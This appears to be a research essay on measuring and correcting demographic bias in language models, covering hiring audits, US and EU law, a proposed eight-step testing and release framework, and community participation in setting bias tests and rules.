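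Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 first overshot neutrality and then settled near it. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, but the researchers tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after debiasing. Llama-3.1-8B had both the strongest preference for Black names and by far the largest empathy gap. A model's bias in one task is evidently a poor guide to its bias in another, so a general push in favour of one group could correct its bias in one task and worsen it in another.

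Other audits have found different groups benefiting. *Can AI Judge You?* describes a large experiment in which models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to Black male names, and another study in which the order of candidates mattered about as much as their demographics. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women, and a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine framing of job advertisements. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended paying her less. A developer who tested only hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favoured women.

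Gao and colleagues reject both the original bias and its reversal, a small tilt towards Black applicants, which seems right for a screening tool with no declared policy. Someone who supports affirmative action might welcome the tilt, since other employers still discriminate against Black applicants. But nobody chose it or told the applicants about it, and it changes with details as irrelevant as the wording of a careers page. A White applicant has lost an interview for no stated reason, and the advantage to Black applicants may vanish with the next model.

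Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the tilt from inside the model. Instead of subtracting a bias direction altogether, as Chand and colleagues did, they moved each applicant to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

h′ = h − (h · u − b)u,

where h is the model's internal vector, u is the direction associated with race or gender, scaled to length one, and b is the midpoint. This kept the gap below 2.5 percentage points in every test, at a cost of between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. It suits a decision where race should not count. Whether the edited model could still give correct answers about the draft or about occupational inequality is unclear, because the researchers tested only hiring decisions and general ability.

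### US law and government purchasing

American employment law has a version of each position. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without good reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has covered both.

The law on disparate treatment now leans firmly towards equal treatment. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Confirms Title VII’s Standard Is the Same* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, holding that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of evidence than members of minorities. An employer whose model favoured Black applicants could therefore face the same kind of claim as one whose model favoured White applicants. Some exceptions to identical treatment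 remain, including religious accommodation.

US law on disparate impact in employment is in dispute. Traditionally, workers had to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer could then show that the practice served a legitimate business purpose, and the workers could reply that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the federal guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw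 its guidelines.

None of this repeals the statute, and an opinion from the Justice Department is not a court ruling. Gao and colleagues note that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the commission under an earlier policy, defends disparate-impact law as a way to test whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Her argument is particularly strong for AI, because an employer may be unable to explain why a model rejected someone, let alone identify any intent behind the rejection.

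Changes like these can also make the benchmarks outdated. Wang and colleagues' legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024, so a model could in principle lose marks for following later rulings.

The federal government also influences models as a customer. The 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, and defines it to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, as well as discrimination by race or sex. But the order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

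In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, put this into practice in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Sellers must provide documents such as a summary of the model's training and risks, and must give users a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

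Agencies have since adopted different wording. The General Services Administration, which handles much civilian purchasing, issued a contract clause effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Sellers must make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factually, and the government may test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a day later the Pentagon issued guidance that keeps the original principles and describes compliance as mandatory.

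These rules probably leave room for factual difference awareness. A model that correctly explains who must register for the draft, or which groups are underrepresented in a profession, follows the truthfulness principle. But a model trained to give the benchmark's answers on affirmative action would be harder to sell to the Pentagon. The order allows value judgments that the user asks for or can readily find out about, so a developer might comply by disclosing the value judgment and letting the customer switch it off.

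## How can developers test for and limit these harms?

Developers can catch most of the harms described so far by measuring how well a model serves each group separately, before and after a change, and by refusing to release it if it serves any marginalised group much worse than before. The table breaks this into eight steps. Researchers have proposed some of them, and the rest, marked as inferred, follow from the evidence. No study has tested all eight together.

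| Step | Who proposes it | Harm it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm and who bears it | Wang and colleagues | Correcting a difference that hurts nobody, or missing one that does |
| 2. Record results for every pair of perceiver and experiencer before changing anything | Inferred from the work of Hou and colleagues and Chand and colleagues | A gap that closes from the wrong side |
| 3. Set a direction, so that the worse-served group improves | Inferred, partly from Cabello and colleagues | Levelling down |
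| 4. Test on text written by the group as well as about it | Cabello and colleagues | Better descriptions with worse service |
| 5. Test kinds of bias that nobody targeted, and intersections of groups | Chand and colleagues | Spillover |
| 6. Read answers for unsupported assumptions | Goel and colleagues | Sympathy that misrepresents the person |
| 7. Compare with doing nothing | Chand and colleagues | A correction worse than the original bias |
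| 8. Monitor after release | Goel and colleagues for updates, otherwise inferred | Harms that appear only in real use |

### Before changing the model

A complaint such as "the model is biased against immigrants" is too vague to test. For a support chatbot, a testable version might be "immigrants who write about money get answers about immigration". Wang and colleagues, who built the difference-awareness benchmarks, argue that developers should tie bias to a specific harm. Several well-known benchmarks instead define bias as any asymmetry between groups, which can miss unequal harm from equal treatment. In one of their examples, wrongly assuming that someone is a terrorist does more damage to a Muslim than to an atheist. A model that made this mistake equally often about both groups would pass a symmetry test and still harm Muslims more. The case for tying bias to specific harms rests on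 argument, since no experiment has compared developers who do this with developers who don't.

The second step requires a grid covering both parties, because most fairness tests break results down by only one, usually the person described. In the earlier four-cell example, both groups received an average of 53 before any correction, so a test by experiencer alone would have missed that each persona favoured its own group by ten points.

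Hou and colleagues needed about 37 million ratings per model for their full grid, largely because they tested 881 pairs of identities. A developer could start with four groups and one name for each, which makes 16 pairs, or 8,000 ratings for 500 stories. This smaller grid would miss differences between names such as "a Latina" and "a Latino". The developer should also count refusals, which can distort the averages.

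The third step is to decide, before seeing any results, which way the scores should move. Cabello and colleagues measure fairness as the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, because they hold that fairness should serve whoever is worst off. But that gap also shrinks when the best-served group's score falls, so the developer also has to require that the worst-served group's score rise. Mittelstadt and colleagues' work on levelling down supports this requirement, and their income example showed that it can be met with some loss of accuracy.

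A developer also can't demand every kind of equality at once. Cabello and colleagues cite proofs that some fairness measures are incompatible unless the groups have identical underlying rates or the classifier is perfect. For emotion ratings, higher is not always better, so the developer could ask the people who wrote the stories how strongly they felt and try to match their answers.

### Testing the changed model

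Developers can test for stereotypes about a group by putting its name into sentences, and test how well a model serves the group by using text its members wrote. Cabello and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a model to work equally well for everyone should measure that directly and treat removing stereotypes as a separate goal. The best evidence for testing both comes from the detoxified versions of GPT-2, which produced less abuse but became much worse at handling African American English.

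Developers still need this test when their training data are balanced. Cabello and colleagues point out that even if people with dyslexia are fairly represented in the data, a model may understand them less well because their spelling varies more. Researchers could also test the text that members of a group read, but they rarely do because they would need to know who the readers were. This omission is serious for chatbots, since users have to read the answers.

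Chand and colleagues want developers to test every dimension of bias before deploying a correction, because stereotyping often rose on dimensions that nobody had targeted. Developers should also report changes in language ability. The three largest improvements on untargeted dimensions in the study all came from BiasEdit, but in one of those cases the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. Results for one model also do not reliably predict results for another. Averaged over all the interventions, stereotyping increased in Gemma-2B and DeepSeek-7B after debiasing.

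Separate tests for race and gender can still miss a problem that affects Black women. Chand and colleagues cite research showing that fairness to each group separately does not guarantee fairness where groups overlap, but neither they nor Goel and colleagues tested these overlaps. Malik and colleagues' results support testing them, since adding age and gender changed how models treated Confucian personas. Developers can't test every combination, because nine identities already make 36 pairs before adding age or language. A sensible choice would be to test the combinations most common among a product's users, plus any that involve a group with poor results in the first round.

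Developers also have to check the content of the replies. Goel and colleagues found the models' unsupported explanations only because they looked for them separately from refusals and crisis advice. Their judging model recorded whether each reply mentioned the writer's identity, offered a resource for that group, blamed the identity for the distress, used a stereotype, or affirmed the identity. These distinctions matter because a test that penalised every mention of identity would mostly penalise offers of a suitable helpline. On the suicidal Reddit posts, 16.9% of replies to marginalised writers mentioned their identity, but only 1.9% blamed it for their distress.

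It helps to compare a model's replies to two versions of a post that differ only in the writer's stated identity. In one pair, the model described a writer who had said "I'm straight" as ashamed of "your emotions". When the post began "I'm bisexual" instead, it described the writer as ashamed of "your bisexuality". A reader who saw only the second reply might think it perceptive and not notice that the stated identity had changed the model's response.

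Goel and colleagues propose that developers include this check in documented audits before deployment and use the failures they find to guide corrections. Each correction needs its own test, since even the clinicians' instructions had side effects.

### A release decision

Chand and colleagues first ran all their tests on every unmodified model and saved the scores. Without that baseline, they could not have found that interventions against stereotypes about professions left models, on average, with a worse combined score for professions. The two-stage method for difference awareness needs the same comparison, since it lowered some models' overall accuracy. The baseline also shows whom the existing bias is harming, so comparing against it does not favour inaction.

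Suppose a company wants to replace its support chatbot with a debiased version. It measures how often each version correctly addresses the problem that the user described. All the numbers are invented:

| Users | Current model | Debiased model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant group | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Black users | 72% | 91% | +19 |
| Disabled users | 76% | 91% | +15 |
| Trans users | 80% | 92% | +12 |
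| Immigrants | 84% | 78% | −6 |
| Average of the four marginalised groups | 78% | 88% | +10 |

The new model gives immigrants an answer that misses their problem 22% of the time, up from 16%. A company that looked only at the marginalised average would still release it, because the gap between that average and the dominant group's score has closed from ten points to zero. A company that looked only at the lowest group score would also release it, because that score has risen from 72% to 78%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups has narrowed too, from 16 points to 14.

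The company could also add a rule that no marginalised group may lose more than two points. Immigrants lose six, so under this rule the company couldn't release the model as it stands. The rule is an inference from the evidence on levelling down and spillover, and none of the studies proposes it. It adds a protection that the third step lacks, because a change that helps the worst-served group can still harm another marginalised group.

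Under this rule, Black, disabled and trans users must keep using the worse version while the company holds the model back, even though each of these groups would gain at least twice as much as immigrants would lose. Someone who cares most about the total benefit, or about whoever is worst off, would release it. But the company can usually also find out what went wrong in the answers to immigrants and try to fix it. If months of work fail to remove the loss, the case for release becomes much stronger, and the company should then say publicly who loses and by how much.

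### How many answers are enough?

A difference between groups can be chance if the developer has tested too few answers. For two groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent answers needed from each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% significance level, so the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty if none existed. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five.

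On the suicidal Reddit posts, Gemini blamed identity in 4.6% of replies to marginalised writers and 0.5% of replies to majority writers. With those rates,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0489 / 0.00168 ≈ 230 answers per group.

A sample of 230 answers per group is close to the minimum, since a developer would expect only about eleven cases in one group and one in the other. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, needs about 280 per group. Testing nine marginalised groups separately, with a correction for multiple comparisons, takes about 380 per group. Smaller differences require far more answers, and distinguishing a rate of 1.5% from 0.5% takes about 1,550 per group.

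The answers also have to be independent. Ten replies to one post don't count as ten independent answers, because something in the post may cause the same mistake every time. Goel and colleagues therefore treated each post as one unit, averaging the replies to the nine marginalised identities and to the four majority identities, then comparing the two averages. This pairing usually requires fewer posts than the formula suggests, because each post serves as its own comparison. But averaging over nine identities hid how badly immigrants fared, at 14%, so developers also need the figure for each identity.

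In the invented release decision, 230 answers to immigrants from each model would be too few. The six-point fall would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the company could not rule out that nothing had changed. If the new model really served immigrants as well as the old one, the company would need about 4,150 unpaired answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that any loss was below two points.

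A maximum-loss rule must therefore specify who has the burden of proof. If a company may release a model unless a test proves harm, a small test makes release easier, and the smallest groups get the least protection. If the company must prove that no group loses more than the margin, it may need thousands of answers per group. A reasonable compromise would be to use paired prompts and collect more answers before release if any measured loss exceeds the margin.

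### After release

The EU's AI Act calls the last step post-market monitoring. Its definition, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers everything providers do to gather and review experience with their systems so that they can correct problems quickly. For identity assumptions, Goel and colleagues propose repeating the audit after every model update.

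Monitoring could also show whether a model drops a wrong assumption when the user corrects it, or returns to the assumption ten messages later. The experiment could not show this because it covered only one reply to each post. A developer could count how often users reject the model's account of their problem, though no study has tested whether that would reveal these harms.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works well for a group. Cabello and colleagues quote other researchers' concern that biased predictions may discourage minorities from using a system, which leaves even less data about them. Complaints from immigrants could therefore fall after an update because the answers improved or because immigrants stopped using the system.

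### What does testing by group cost in privacy?

To compare groups, a developer needs a way to tell who belongs to each. Inventing the identity, for example by adding "I'm an immigrant" to an existing post, avoids most of this problem. Added sentences work for the paired reading in step six, and invented personas work for the grid in step two. Step four needs text from people whose group the developer knows or guesses, because one added sentence doesn't make a post read as though an immigrant wrote it.

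Recording which users are gay or Muslim is risky because a leak could expose them to relatives, employers or governments. Guessing people's identities without their permission, as Gabriel and colleagues did when they had GPT-4 infer the race of Reddit users, mislabels some of them. Combining categories adds to the danger, since a group such as disabled trans immigrants in one city may contain a single person. A leak would often do the most harm to the people a bias test could help most. Paid volunteers who understand the purpose are probably the safest source of text, although people who decline to volunteer may write differently.

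### What EU law now permits

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* covers race or ethnicity, health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership. It also covers biometric data used to identify a person. Sex, age and immigration status are not on the list, though immigration records may reveal a person's ethnic origin.

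The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A company with an ordinary support chatbot can now rely on it, but only exceptionally, where the data are strictly necessary, and under six conditions:

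- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
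- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A chatbot that misreads suicidal immigrants would plausibly meet this condition, but one that writes slightly less warm condolence letters to some groups might not.

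These conditions don't fit the eight steps perfectly. The first condition encourages developers to use invented identities, so a company that wants real users' data should be ready to explain why it needs text by members of the group. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard for an independent auditor to check the results. Deleting the data protects the volunteers, but the company may then have to recruit new ones to repeat the test after the next update.

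Developers cannot avoid the limits on sensitive data by testing early. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, but other EU law, including data protection law, still does.

The new permission also does not require anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must look for it, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Companies may therefore use sensitive data to test for bias well before the law requires any of them to test.

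*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards on special categories of data. The EU's data protection bodies had been more accepting in January, when, according to National Law Review, they recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to robust safeguards. The final text keeps the old conditions but lets far more companies process this data under them. The effect will depend largely on whether regulators check a company's claim that no other data would have worked.

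### What do laboratories report by group?

AI laboratories publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The table of contents of a June 2026 card from Anthropic lists mental health evaluations on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating. Its bias and integrity section covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The headings group the tests by topic, and none mentions results broken down by the user's race, religion, dialect or immigration status, although the sections themselves could include such results.

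The question-answering benchmark does cover social groups. In an item that Wang and colleagues describe, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the question is who could not understand the discussion. The right answer is that there is not enough information. This tests whether a model makes unsupported assumptions about people in a story, but not how well it answers a disabled person who asks for help.

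Political even-handedness is less closely related to group harm. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls it "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias" and defines it as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A model could treat both sides of the immigration debate equally well and still tell a lonely immigrant that his visa is the reason he is lonely. Other developers' tests have also had gaps, such as the neglect of gender-diverse people that Ovalle and colleagues found in 2024.

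Laboratories could fill part of this gap with little extra work. They already test how models respond to messages about suicide and self-harm. They could add a sentence to the same messages identifying the sender as a member of a particular group, then publish each group's results before and after a correction, including the number of answers and refusals. They would not need to learn any user's identity.

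## What say should affected groups have?

Affected groups should help decide what counts as harm, and they should be able to delay a correction that might hurt them. The main reason is fairness, because there is little evidence that participation makes a language model work better for the people who take part. Under the eight steps for testing a correction, the developer still chooses which harm to measure, how much any group may lose and whether to release the model.

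### Who decides what counts as bias?

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that calling a model's behaviour "bias" is a value judgement. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, and about a third gave no apparent ethical reason for their concern. Thirty papers named unfair access to things such as jobs or credit as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

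The review makes three recommendations to people who work on bias:

- Draw on research outside computing about language and social hierarchy, and treat demeaning descriptions as harmful in themselves.
- State which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.
- Study how affected people actually use language, and rethink the power relations between them and the technologists.

Blodgett and colleagues say that debiasing usually leaves those power relations alone because it assumes the system should exist and leaves decisions about it to technologists. They retell a story about an Apple employee who was working on speech recognition for several kinds of English, including Singaporean and Indian. When he asked about African American English, his boss replied that Apple's products were for the premium market. A bias score could not have detected that decision because there was nothing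 to test yet.

The same problem arises with the empathy gap. A developer may count extra warmth in a letter from one refugee to another as bias, while the refugees think it is the best thing about the letter. The developer's view prevails unless the refugees have some way to change the definition of bias.

### Being consulted

Consultation gives people the least power, because whoever asks the questions can ignore the answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. A survey of that size can influence a company, but it provides little information about small groups, because a group that makes up 1% of the population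 would have about ten participants.

Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023), in *Bound by the Bounty*, asked queer people what they thought of bias bounties, a form of consultation in which a company invites the public to find harmful outputs, often for prizes, and scores the entries by its own criteria. Some of the researchers had entered Twitter's 2021 bounty and thought its criteria missed common harms to queer people.

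At two workshops during a 2022 conference on AI fairness, volunteers formed nine teams of roughly three to five people. Their task was to improve the bounty criteria, but several teams also questioned whether companies should own bounties at all. One team said the right finding is often "you should not be doing this", which a bounty cannot reward. The workshops produced recommendations but did not change any system.

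### Supplying data

People can supply the data for debiasing a model without having any say in the process. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce anti-LGBTQ+ bias in 16 models by training them further on 4.3 million tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. They collected the tweets through Twitter's research service, not from people who had joined the project, and removed identifying details.

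Mozilla runs a project in which people donate recordings of their speech in many languages. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) credits the project with showing the value of open contribution, but points out that donating recordings does not settle who governs them or how others may reuse them. Speakers of Indigenous languages have raised similar concerns about machine translation. Most of those consulted for *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) welcomed it, but many wanted a direct part in building it.

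### Writing the tests

Felkner and colleagues gave LGBTQ+ people more influence over the test than over the training data. They recruited 295 adults through university mailing lists, community chat groups and social media, and report no payment. The participants described stereotypes that had harmed them. The researchers turned the answers into 182 phrases and combined these with names and identities to make 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". As with StereoSet, the ideal score is 50 and higher scores mean more stereotyping. The twenty models tested averaged 66.5.

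Other researchers have since adapted the method. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) collected 430 experiences of bias in German-speaking settings from 103 queer participants and turned them into 387 sentence pairs. One of the most common complaints, mentioned 27 times, was that people treated being queer as a phase or as confusion. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) translated the original test into Dutch and asked Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people to rate how relevant and harmful each stereotype was. Participants could also add new stereotypes, which let them correct a test shaped by mostly American respondents.

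A community-built test can expose harms that other tests miss. Ovalle and colleagues used one such test, *WinoQueer*, to study how preference training affects bias against gender-diverse people. But the community members who help build such a test can't make a company run it or act on the result.

### Setting the rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the principles for a model. They used an Anthropic training method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools could not track race, and the researchers excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI. The people who later rated the models received at least $15.50 an hour,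 but the paper does not report what the people who wrote the principles received.

The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. A program sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement s by

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

The cut-off for group-aware consensus (GAC) was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if support is equal in both. This is much stricter than majority rule, and it stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

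It does less for a marginalised group, because the program groups people by opinion rather than social position. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and disabled people make up 5% of each opinion group. If all the disabled voters want a rule and 80% of the others agree, support is 81% in each group. The score is 0.81² ≈ 0.66, so the rule fails. If all the disabled voters oppose a rule that 92% of the others want, the score is about 0.76 and the rule passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is close to accurate for a small group.

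The public adopted one principle that Anthropic's own list lacked, favouring answers that are accessible and flexible for people with disabilities. But several of the 21 example statements that the researchers started with have no counterpart among the final 75 principles. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another was that it should rectify historical injustices. Rival statements that put the common good or individual liberty first also dropped out, because the two opinion groups did not agree on them. The public list has no close equivalent to Anthropic's principle against making unsupported assumptions about the user, which is directly relevant to chatbots that attribute an immigrant's distress to immigration.

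### Holding a veto

The clearest case of a group refusing comes from New Zealand, though it involves data rather than a finished model. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. According to *Power to the People* (2022), the community then had to act to keep companies from getting the recordings, so it set up its own protocols and insisted that any technology built from the data directly and primarily benefit Māori people.

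Some governments and researchers support this kind of control. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that a Colombian law recognises Indigenous communities' rights over their intellectual property, including language data. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) proposes a system that would let Tribal governments in the United States approve, deny and audit requests for their data.

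There seems to be no documented case of a marginalised group blocking the release of a general-purpose language model, or of a debiased version of one. Participants in the bias bounty workshops wanted communities to be able to veto AI systems entirely, but nobody gave them that power.

A veto over a release is harder to justify than one over a group's own data, because people outside the group lose more. In the earlier invented example, an immigrants' organisation with a permanent veto could deny Black, disabled and trans users a much better chatbot. A reasonable but untested compromise would be to let the organisation delay the release for a fixed period, and to require the company to publish its reasons if it then went ahead.

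### Unpaid work and token consultation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. They also argue that much participation already happens as unrecognised work. For instance, people label pictures to prove they are human, and their answers can help train a model. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask participants for consent, let them opt out, and pay them.

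A group that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Dennler and colleagues suggest treating community-run bounties as mutual aid, sustained by their benefit to the community. This protects the group's independence, but it means that people with little money work unpaid. A company could instead pay into a fund run by an independent organisation, which fits one workshop team's view that companies should provide tools and leave governance to others.

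Token consultation is a separate problem, because a company can pay people well and still ignore them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about a tool, not a language model, that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen child welfare reports. The county described its four-year process, which included an ethical review, as a model of responsible governance. But professionals stood in for the affected families, and concerns that families had raised with outside researchers do not appear in the documents, even as rejected suggestions. The ethical reviewers found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate tool. By then, whether to score families at all was no longer under discussion.

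One remedy is to involve people earlier. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in cities has to cover the decision to commission or buy a system, not just feedback after it is in use. Another remedy is to keep a public record of what participants asked for and what happened to each request, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes. A record would not force a company to listen, but it would have made the families' absence in Allegheny County much easier to see.

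Sloane and colleagues also doubt that lasting partnerships suit an industry that wants one product to work everywhere, because each partnership takes time and depends on its setting. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites the reply that participation could grow if it received the kind of investment commercial AI has had. That is plausible, but it is unclear who would pay.

### Who speaks for the group, and at what risk?

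The people who take part are rarely typical of their group. Of the 228 *WinoQueer* respondents who stated their race, about five were Black. Of those who gave their age, 79% were under 30. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers spoke English, had technical knowledge and could attend an academic conference.

Whether a few participants are enough depends on what they are asked to do. Five people can identify a real harm that developers have missed, even if few others have experienced it. But they can't show how common it is, and they have a weak claim to set rules for everyone else. A government may have an even weaker claim to speak for a minority. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) warns that national AI projects can move authority over language to the state and favour its official standard over dialects and Indigenous languages.

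Even in a perfectly representative sample, people would disagree. One workshop team noted that some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to familiar categories, while others find gender categories oppressive in themselves. A chatbot that always acknowledged a user's gender identity would please the first group and irritate the second. Developers can avoid taking sides here by letting users choose how the model describes them and change that choice later. That doesn't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether to release a model.

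Taking part can also be dangerous. Someone who reports a harm to a bias bounty may reveal that they are gay, and people who look for abusive outputs have to read them. The workshop teams suggested making reports anonymous, adding warnings and having local youth centres keep the data.

Protecting people's privacy can make it harder to learn their views. Felkner and colleagues surveyed only adults because including minors would have meant involving their parents, which could out a teenager. As a result, the benchmark leaves out queer teenagers, who are among the people most likely to need a careful chatbot. Huang and colleagues did not break their votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their analysis doesn't show whether disabled people supported the principle about disability.

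### Does participation improve the model for the group?

The most direct evidence comes from Felkner and colleagues, who trained each of the 16 models separately on tweets by the community and on news articles about it. They report that the tweets lowered the bias score by an average of 18.0 points and the news by 10.3, but these averages include an arithmetic error for one model. Calculated from the scores, the averages are 17.0 and 9.3. Either way, the tweets seem far more effective.

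Much of that advantage comes from overshooting. A score below 50 means that a model applies the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people, so a lower score is not always better. Recalculating the results as distances from 50 gives this:

| Further training | Average score | Average distance from 50 | Models below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 16.5 | 0 of 16 |
| News about LGBTQ+ people | 57.2 | 9.2 | 4 of 16 |
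| Tweets on LGBTQ+ topics | 49.5 | 7.5 | 8 of 16 |

The tweets still did slightly better, bringing ten of the 16 models closer to 50 than the news did. But the researchers found tweets by searching for bill numbers and hashtags, which allies and opponents also use, so they can't be sure who wrote them. Tweets also differ from news articles in length, tone and subject. The benefit was smaller for nonbinary and asexual people than for the LGBTQ+ community as a whole. The comparison also tests only the effect of whose words went into the model, so it can't show what giving people a say would do.

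Huang and colleagues' results look more encouraging. The model with the public's principles was less biased than the model with Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, with the largest improvement for disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. Since they differed only in their constitutions, the public's principles probably caused the reduction in bias.

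But that doesn't show that participation caused the difference. The public's list emphasized objectivity more, and a model scores better on the benchmark when it answers that there isn't enough information to judge someone. A developer who wrote the same principles alone would presumably have got the same model. Participation may have helped by producing principles that Anthropic had not thought of, but one comparison can't show that it usually does. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles.

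*The Right to AI* (2025) describes an example from outside language models, in which the people involved helped to design an algorithm for distributing donations. When tested on historical data, the algorithm directed more donations to organisations serving poorer areas with limited access to food than human decision-makers had. The test measured donations to the intended beneficiaries and not just a bias score, but it was a simulation. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, calls the evidence across the field fragmented.

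No study has compared how well the same debiasing project serves the affected group when that group has real power over it and when it doesn't. Researchers could do this by giving two teams the same total budget to debias a support chatbot. One team would choose its tests and corrections alone, while the other would share those decisions with immigrants and pay them for their time. A separate group of immigrants, who did not know which version they were using, could then judge whether the answers addressed their problems.

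There would still be a case for giving people a say even if the result were disappointing. Blodgett and colleagues object to technologists deciding alone what happens to other people, and that objection applies even when the technologists decide well. Being heard may also be valuable in itself, as it was for Palestinians whose partners summarised their difficulties. But if a company asks immigrants what is wrong with its chatbot and then changes nothing, they may trust the company less than if it had never asked.
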